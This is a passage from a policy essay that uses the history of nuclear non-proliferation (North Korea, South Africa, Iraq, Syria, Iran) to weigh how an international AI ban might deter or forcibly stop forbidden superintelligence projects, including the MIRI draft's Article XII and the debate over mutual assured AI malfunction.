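Tolerating Pakistan's nuclear weapons program helped the bomb spread further, because A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A country outside the AI ban could spread dangerous AI with less effort, by sending a copy of its model abroad.

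### North Korea leaves and South Africa joins

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended the decision a day before it took effect. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul. Instead, it negotiated a 1994 agreement under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

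The freeze lasted eight years and ended after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea left the treaty, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first weapon in October 2006. China and Russia voted for these and for harsher ones after later tests. But in March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

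More than three and a half years passed between North Korea's departure from the treaty and its first nuclear test, so other governments had plenty of warning, but they lacked an option they thought was safe. The treaty also let North Korea keep the technology it had obtained as a member. An AI union could at least require a departing member to return or switch off the chips it had received, though it might have to enforce that rule too.

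South Africa built six nuclear bombs while outside the treaty and later gave them up. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found a test site in the Kalahari, and the United States and the Soviet Union pressured South Africa into cancelling its test, but the programme continued. President F. W. de Klerk ended it after he took office in 1989, as Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. He wanted to end his country's isolation. Many people also suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors.

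South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and in 1993 publicly admitted that it had built nuclear bombs. The IAEA compared the remaining uranium with the enrichment plant's operating records and found no sign that any was missing. South African officials had kept production records, unlike Iraq's, and let inspectors visit any site they asked to see. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, and it did so without being forced by inspectors or a foreign army.

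### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Sanctions did not stop North Korea or Pakistan, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that they have deterred other countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. His evidence is a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, his own data on American sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The deterred countries depended on the United States for trade or protection. Sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way, usually because the countries that went ahead were isolated regimes with little to lose. Miller argues that a list of sanctioned countries makes the policy look like a failure because it omits the countries that were deterred.

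Suppose twenty governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea for fear of sanctions. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of one in five, although the policy has prevented sixteen of the twenty programmes.

According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. American pressure ended some programmes that had already begun. South Korea tried to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s but cancelled the order in January 1976, after American officials warned that the alliance was at risk. Taiwan stopped under pressure in the late 1970s and then resumed some of the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of its nuclear institute, defected with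 the CIA's help, and the United States made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Miller (2014) concludes in his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a threat can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions.

This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because countries that depended on the United States often had American protection as well. South Korea may have given up the bomb because it feared losing American troops, or because their presence made a bomb less necessary. The NPT and the suppliers' export rules were also spreading in the 1970s, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of sanctions. Still, Julia MacDonald found the evidence on sanctions in Miller's later book convincing, in a roundtable on the book for ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security.

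Miller's findings suggest that an AI union should announce penalties before any outsider starts a forbidden project, and make them hard to waive. They also suggest that the threat will work best on allies and trading partners, and less well on a large country that makes its own chips, which would resemble the isolated regimes in his data.

### Bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack unanimously.

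The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt to do so, and that Iraq's interest in weapons had been rather unfocused before the attack. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein backed a much more determined secret programme to enrich uranium. Another scholar, Dan Reiter, estimated that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from roughly 400 scientists and technicians before the strike to about 7,000 later. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the work.

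Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. It is impossible to know whether Saddam would have started the secret programme anyway, and a working reactor would have given him another route to a weapon. But the strike did replace a visible project with a hidden one, and the war over Kuwait, which nobody had planned as a way of disarming Iraq, finally stopped the hidden project.

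On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had secretly built at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria, also an NPT member, denied that it was a reactor and cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it very likely had been one, and the agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. No evidence has emerged that Syria rebuilt it.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, compiles every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. The study found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably deter attackers. States were more likely to strike when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear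 Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) summarise this research and a companion study of what the strikes achieved. Most attacks took place during wars, and by 2012 only the two Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria had taken place in peacetime. Some strikes slowed the target's progress. Conditions favoured the two Israeli raids because each country had concentrated its work in one place. A raid could also scare off foreign suppliers, as when France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981. In 1991, by contrast, American aircraft missed much of Iraq's programme because the United States did not know where it was.

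They did not expect a strike on Iran to achieve much, because its nuclear facilities were scattered, some were probably secret, and Iranian engineers could rebuild whatever was destroyed. They also thought a strike was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile and air attacks in 2024, and strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities followed in 2025.

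### Iran from 2002 to the June 2025 strikes

Iran has been an NPT member since 1970, and its opponents have tried almost every tool against its nuclear program. An exile group revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council passed six resolutions over the next four years, most of which imposed or tightened sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the machines that spin uranium gas to separate the uranium-235 needed for a bomb.

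The United States and Israel reportedly developed Stuxnet, a computer worm that changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines around the end of 2009, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

From 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, and the United States penalised foreign banks that handled the trade. Under a deal with six powers in July 2015, Iran agreed to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235. In return, most of the nuclear sanctions ended. American officials estimated that the deal would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

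The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. In May 2018 President Trump left the deal anyway, objecting that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles, and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, if necessary by lifting some sanctions imposed for other reasons. Otherwise a government has little reason to make concessions that are hard to reverse in exchange for relief.

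The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. If any of the main participants complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the six sanctions resolutions came back into force in September. Russia and China say this had no legal effect. An AI union could write a similar rule into its treaty, though it would need the great powers' consent beforehand and their cooperation afterwards.

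On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American aircraft attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

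### What inspectors know at the end of 2026

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board, estimates how much enriched uranium Iran had when the attacks began.

| Enrichment level | Uranium in gas form on 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The last row matters most. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as a rough yardstick for one weapon, so this is enough for ten if Iran enriches it further. Little further enrichment is needed. About seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only four more to reach the 90% usual in weapons.

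Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where this material is. According to ThePrint, the IAEA and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of it had survived, and diplomats said much of it had been stored in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA had seen in satellite images that vehicles were moving regularly near the tunnel entrance. As of September, the agency still believed that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

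The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. They may have missed a fourth. Iran says this plant was also attacked, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make them.

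Before the first strikes in June 2025, inspectors carried out almost daily inspections in Iran, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By February 2026, Iran had let them into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once since the strikes, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, though not into the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Intense fighting wound down in April, but inspectors have since visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

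An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman told state television that the strikes were to blame for Iran's "non-compliance", according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported that in late November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of threatened sites while refusing to condemn the attacks on them. Western governments reply that the duty to admit inspectors continues in wartime and that no technical obstacle prevents visits.

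The IAEA board's June 2025 finding concerned Iran's conduct before the bombing, so the bombing cannot excuse it. But Iran's fear that inspections will help an attacker is at least partly genuine. Military action followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Coe and Vaynman described this problem, in which the information needed to prove compliance also helps an enemy choose targets.

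The formal procedure has moved slowly. The board needed a separate resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, and adopted it on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. A joint Western statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), calls the delay "patience and prudence". Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

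Iran could still follow North Korea out of the treaty. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said in November that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided to leave. Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, so the strikes may well have delayed a bomb, but they also left other governments unable to estimate Iran's breakout time with much confidence. The strikes may also have damaged the wider non-proliferation regime. The Soufan Center (2025) argues that the United States undermined the credibility of rules it had helped to create.

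### Who was stopped and who was tolerated

| State | Standing under the NPT | Great powers' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | United States accepted its undeclared weapons | Kept the bomb |
| India | Never joined | United States wanted it as a partner | Kept the bomb and regained nuclear trade |
| Pakistan | Never joined | China helped it, United States needed it in Afghanistan | Kept the bomb |
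| North Korea | Left in 2003 | China would not let it collapse, Russia later weakened sanctions | Kept the bomb |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Isolated, with fewer threats after the Cold War | Gave up its bombs |
| South Korea, Taiwan | Members | Relied on the United States, which opposed their programmes | Stopped |
| Iraq, Syria | Members | No patron prevented the Israeli strikes | No bomb |
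| Iran | Member | Russia and China opposed its referral but did not defend it militarily | No known bomb, uranium unaccounted for |

The states that were bombed were all members of the treaty, while the three that never joined eventually won some form of acceptance. Part of the reason is legal, since a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. Timing also mattered, because Israel had probably assembled its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed, and attacking a state is far more dangerous once it has the bomb. An AI union should avoid this pattern. If joining exposes a government to inspections, accusations and perhaps air strikes, while staying out leads to a negotiated exemption, a government that wants dangerous AI would do better to stay out.

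Patrons explain much of the rest. Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all relied on the United States to some extent, which gave it influence over them. It used that influence fully against the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes, but it accepted Israel's silence about its weapons, and it cared more about fighting the Soviet Union than about stopping Pakistan's programme. A patron can therefore stop a nuclear programme or protect it, depending on what else it wants from the client. Patrons do not explain every case. South Africa built its bombs without a powerful protector, and North Korea's artillery gave it some safety before it had a nuclear weapon.

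After a major war, the union's leading members would still need the help of recent allies. If one of those allies had a forbidden AI project, the leading members would be tempted to certify each year that it did not exist, as two American presidents did for Pakistan.

### Can the world live with a few exceptions?

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026, which is reasonable to call a success if the goal is to keep the number of nuclear powers low. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the four nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had nearly 500 warheads, and that India and Pakistan had most of them. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although India and Pakistan have fought each other since their nuclear tests.

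Advocates of an AI ban would call the same result a failure. Deterrence can restrain a government that owns a bomb, because the weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it and the government fears retaliation. A superintelligence that its builders cannot control might cause a catastrophe without anyone deciding to attack, so threatening its owners would not help. On this view, the union could not safely accommodate an outsider that had succeeded, as the United States accommodated India, because by then the damage might be irreversible.

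If twelve outsiders tried to build the forbidden system and the union had an independent two-in-three chance of stopping each, it would expect to stop eight. That would be a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but the chance of stopping all twelve would be less than 1%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the union would need about a 99% chance of stopping each. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible numbers, preventing every case would be much harder than preventing most of them.

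Sceptics think the comparison assumes what advocates need to prove. If advanced AI mainly gives its owner military or economic power, rivals might deter its misuse much as they deter nuclear attack, and a ban with a few exceptions would still reduce the danger. The nuclear record cannot settle this dispute, which is about what AI would do once built. Governments have been willing to bomb reactors in countries without nuclear weapons, but none has yet attacked a nuclear-armed state to disarm it, as a union that could tolerate no exceptions might have to do.

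## Sabotage and military force against forbidden AI projects

A union that could tolerate no exceptions would need a plan for a project that continued despite sanctions and offers. Most arms control treaties leave that problem to the Security Council, but Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a member sabotage or bomb an AI project to stop it.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The article allows a member to act on credible evidence that another member, an outsider, a former member or a non-state group is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the draft's rules, or is about to. An outsider can therefore become a target even though it never accepted those rules.

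Unless the matter is urgent, members are supposed to try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. If those fail, they may take "Protective Actions" that are necessary and proportionate. These include cyber operations, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware and the facilities that directly support the forbidden project.

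The acting member must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves its commanders a lot of discretion. It may not use the operation to annex territory, overthrow a government or take resources. When it attacks, or as soon as security permits, it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the union certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once inspectors have verified that the chips are gone, or once it itself decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression.

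Members can strike without permission, and the Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose extra monitoring or call for sanctions. As in other disputes, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, but a smaller member could not. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines for answering accusations will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but they admit that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

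They put all this in writing, although similar treaties often leave it unsaid, because they consider the threat of force essential to the ban and because a written clause can also limit what an attacker does. As precedents they cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that states carry out such attacks, but they don't establish that the attacks are legal.

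### Self-defence before an attack

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so fast, and do so much harm, that self-defence may have to begin before anyone has built it.

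Lawyers would object most strongly to striking before an attack is imminent. Some hold that Article 51 applies only once an attack has begun. Others accept a slightly wider right of self-defence, which they usually trace to the *Caroline* case. In 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that needs another three months hardly meets that test, especially if the union has had time to try sanctions.

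The Bush administration argued in 2002 that governments should adapt the idea of imminence to modern weapons. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General disagreed in 2004. It concluded that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take it to the Security Council rather than attack on its own, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". In 2005 the International Court of Justice said that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not let states use force to protect their perceived security interests more generally.

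A union could argue that a threat is imminent when the last chance to prevent it is about to pass, and some lawyers define "imminent" that way. This definition suits superintelligence better than Webster's test does, because defense may be impossible after that point. But the union would need to know when the last chance was, and any government that feared a rival's growing power could make the same claim.

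Lawyers could also argue that a government building a system it expects to control may be reckless but is not attacking anyone, so there is no attack to defend against. If the union mainly fears an accident, it might plead necessity instead. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker wrecked outside its territorial waters, to burn off oil that threatened the Cornish coast, and no government protested. But that ship had been abandoned, unlike a state's data centre. The UN's International Law Commission holds that necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules, and most lawyers think those include the ban on aggression.

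A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never signed it, so the promise not to treat a strike as aggression would bind only members. Even among members, the precedent for consent in advance is discouraging. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone, if joint action proved impossible, solely to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and Turkish troops are still there.

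The law is less clear on cyber sabotage than on bombing. The Tallinn Manual (2013), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its legal experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to count as an armed attack. An operation that spoiled a training run without breaking any equipment might not count as a use of force, though the target could still complain that the operation violated its sovereignty.

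The Security Council has wide freedom to decide what threatens peace, so its approval would settle most disputes about whether an attack on a forbidden AI project is legal. After a war, the victors could write the AI ban into a ceasefire resolution and authorise force against violations. They would need to specify who decides whether a violation has occurred. In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches of the 1991 ceasefire had revived the Council's earlier permission to use force. France, Russia and many lawyers replied that only the Council could decide whether the breaches had that effect.

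### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rival powers might threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the system might destroy everyone. Each power would therefore rather disable the other's project than let it finish, and fear of sabotage would discourage both from racing. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike.

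MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research. To reduce the risk of accidental war, they would have governments discuss their red lines, start with mild interference and escalate gradually, and agree on ways to verify what data centres are doing. They would also discourage governments from protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals saw it as preparation for a race.

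MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also takes the idea seriously. It says that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, and that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects that a country that sabotaged its rival while expanding its own AI programme would probably provoke escalation, but that an offer to slow down together would make a settlement easier. A union whose members obeyed the ban could honestly make that offer, which would give its threats an advantage over threats between racing rivals. The union could no longer make the offer honestly if it captured an enemy's project and kept it running.

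### What critics of MAIM dispute

Critics doubt that such attacks are possible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, an American research organisation, Mazarr argues that the United States and China could not hit hundreds of AI-related targets in each other's homelands without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development depends on a fragile supply chain and on enormous data centres that are hard to bury or hide. Both may be right, since destroying a few sites could stop the largest training runs but not smaller ones. The MIRI draft also forbids runs that need only about a thousand chips for 12 days, so a union enforcing it might have to hit hundreds of targets.

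A second dispute is about how well governments can observe each other's AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better methods can make up for less hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials this way in January 2025. A government might miss a breakthrough, or attack a data centre meant only for ordinary cloud services. Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", partly because a state that reached superintelligence first could block any later attack, which gives its rival a reason to strike early.

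Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and that MAIM's rules for communication and verification reduce them. That is a good reply if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is wrong and AI research suddenly accelerates, the promise might not last. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI draft's four authors, thinks it could take days or weeks.

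Mazarr also recommends hiding, dispersing and protecting data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This might calm two nervous rivals in peacetime, but a union formed after a later war would inherit data centres designed to survive attack. It could also worsen the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes.

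Delaney breaks the MAIM forecast into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and the two countries' roles could be reversed. If the figures are roughly right, a union should not count on this kind of deterrence to appear without an agreement.

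Some research from 2026 explores ways to make a preventive attack unnecessary. *Demonstrating Restraint* models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state tries to show its rival that it would not use this advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. A convincing signal might reassure a government that fears domination, but it would do little for a union that fears nobody can control the system, because a state with good intentions could still cause an accident.

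### How likely does failure have to be?

A simple model shows when a threat should deter an outsider. The outsider gains G if its forbidden project succeeds and loses P if the union stops it. If q is the chance that the union both detects and stops the project, going ahead is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × G > q × P

which is the same as saying that q is less than G / (G + P).

If G = 10 and P = 20, the outsider should give up once q exceeds one third. If the union has a 60% chance of detecting the project and a 50% chance of stopping a project it has detected, q is 30%. The outsider can expect to gain 1, so it goes ahead. If the union raises its chance of stopping a detected project to 60%, q rises to 36% and the outsider expects to lose 0.8, so it should give up. These numbers are invented, but they show that a small improvement in enforcement can change a government's decision.

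The outsider's beliefs are what matter. The third row of the table assumes the outsider sees only an 80% chance that the union would dare to act on what it had detected. The last row assumes the outsider would lose very little by being stopped.

| Chance of detection | Chance the union acts | Chance that action succeeds | P | Chance of being stopped | Dividing line | Outsider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
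| 60% | 100% | 50% | 20 | 30% | 33% | Goes ahead |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 20 | 36% | 33% | Gives up |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 20 | 29% | 33% | Goes ahead |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 2 | 36% | 83% | Goes ahead |

The last row resembles an objection that Mazarr and two RAND colleagues raised against MAIM. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the outsider might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that graduated sabotage could push it towards less dangerous methods.

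The objection is serious for Article XII, which allows force to stop the project but not to punish. Most of P would have to come from elsewhere, such as sanctions that continue after the strike or the loss of chips the outsider needs for ordinary business. A union could make the threat more frightening by allowing punitive attacks, but it would lose much of its claim to be acting in self-defence.

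A threat that deters may still be too weak to stop anyone who ignores it. In the second row, the outsider should give up, but if it miscalculated and went ahead, it would have a 64% chance of success. A union that thinks one success could be fatal would want a much better chance of stopping a project than deterrence alone requires.

### Leaders who see no danger

Scher and colleagues call the incentive to break the ban "illusory" because they believe a race to superintelligence would end in disaster for the winner too. On this view, an informed government would stay out of the race even if no one was watching, and inspections would mainly reassure governments that their rivals understood the danger.

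The model can include this by adding c, the chance of catastrophe, and L, the resulting loss, as in the earlier calculation for two great powers. The gain from success is then no longer G but

(1 − c) × G − c × L

With L again nine times the benefit of winning, a leader who puts the risk at 10% expects no gain, so the union does not need to threaten her. If she puts it at 5%, her expected gain is 5, down from 10 with no risk, and a 20% chance of being stopped is enough to deter her. At 2%, the gain is 8 and the chance needed is about 29%, so even the weaker enforcement in the table's first row would work. But deterring a leader who sees no risk still takes a one-in-three chance of being stopped.

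Few leaders seem to see it as Scher and colleagues do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it. Experts disagree as well. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest put the chance lower, and with the invented stakes above, a government that accepted their estimates would have something to gain.

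*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also tries to identify when pausing serves a state's own interest, using a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. The result depends partly on who is ahead. A leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, but a state that is behind has a reason to cut corners to catch up. Many of the outsiders that a union would worry about would be behind.

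The union also has to deal with whichever outside government is least worried about the danger. If twenty governments each have an independent 10% chance of concluding that the danger is negligible, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Sharing evidence about the danger could lower that 10% and would cost much less than an air force. A government that had just lost a war to the people presenting the evidence would be harder to persuade, since it would have good reason to suspect them of wanting to keep it weak.

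### Striking without proof

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro ask why states start preventive wars when a rival's power grows because it chooses to build weapons. They argue that if everyone could see that choice, the threat of war would deter the rival, which would know that a dangerous programme would bring an attack. But if the programme can be hidden, the rival may try to finish it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its opponent knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence.

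In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that has no weapons program. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the suspected weapons did not exist.

As the ban works better, the union needs stronger evidence before it uses force, because a larger share of alarms will be false. Suppose 10% of countries outside the union are running a forbidden project, and intelligence raises an alarm about 60% of the cheaters and 5% of the rest. About 57% of alarms are then correct. If deterrence improves and only 2% are cheating, only about 20% of alarms are correct with the same intelligence, so a union that struck after every alarm would usually hit an innocent country.

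A country outside the union could reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by admitting inspectors. The union could make this easier by promising not to use the inspectors' findings to choose military targets, though governments may find that promise hard to believe after the strikes on Iran. The union could also start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as cutting off a suspect's power supply or seizing a shipment of chips. These would still harm an innocent country, but the union could restore the power or return the chips once it discovered its mistake.

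### An outsider with nuclear weapons

The countries outside the ban that are most able to build superintelligence may also have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI systems were visibly improving themselves.

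They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, but imposed a naval blockade instead and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. A blockade could keep new chips from an outsider, but it would not remove those already in its data centres. For a similar settlement, the outsider would probably have to accept inspections and receive some concession in return.

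In 1969 the Soviet Union came closer to disarming a nuclear power. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier and had few ways to deliver one. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to agree to border talks and leave Beijing for a time. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China kept its weapons.

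More recent fighting suggests that a limited attack on a nuclear power need not start a nuclear war. India bombed Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and the following month Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers on the ground. Neither Pakistan nor Russia used a nuclear weapon. But both attacks took place during fighting that had already begun, and neither threatened the survival of the country attacked. A government that believed its AI project would decide its future might see an attack on its data centres as a threat to its survival.

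Whether a union should risk war to stop a project depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the project is. For example, a nuclear-armed outsider might have a 30% chance of building superintelligence, and a strike might halve that chance. If the strike also has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, it causes 100 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would kill all eight billion people with probability c, the strike prevents 1.2 billion × c expected deaths, which is more than it causes only if c is above about 8%. At 20% it prevents 240 million, and at 1% only 12 million. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out much of what matters, including the possibility that a failed strike would make the outsider hurry.

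Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in a 2023 *Time* article that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Someone who thinks extinction is otherwise almost certain can defend this position consistently. But a union would include governments with very different estimates of the risk of extinction, and those within range of the outsider's missiles would have the most to lose from a mistake.

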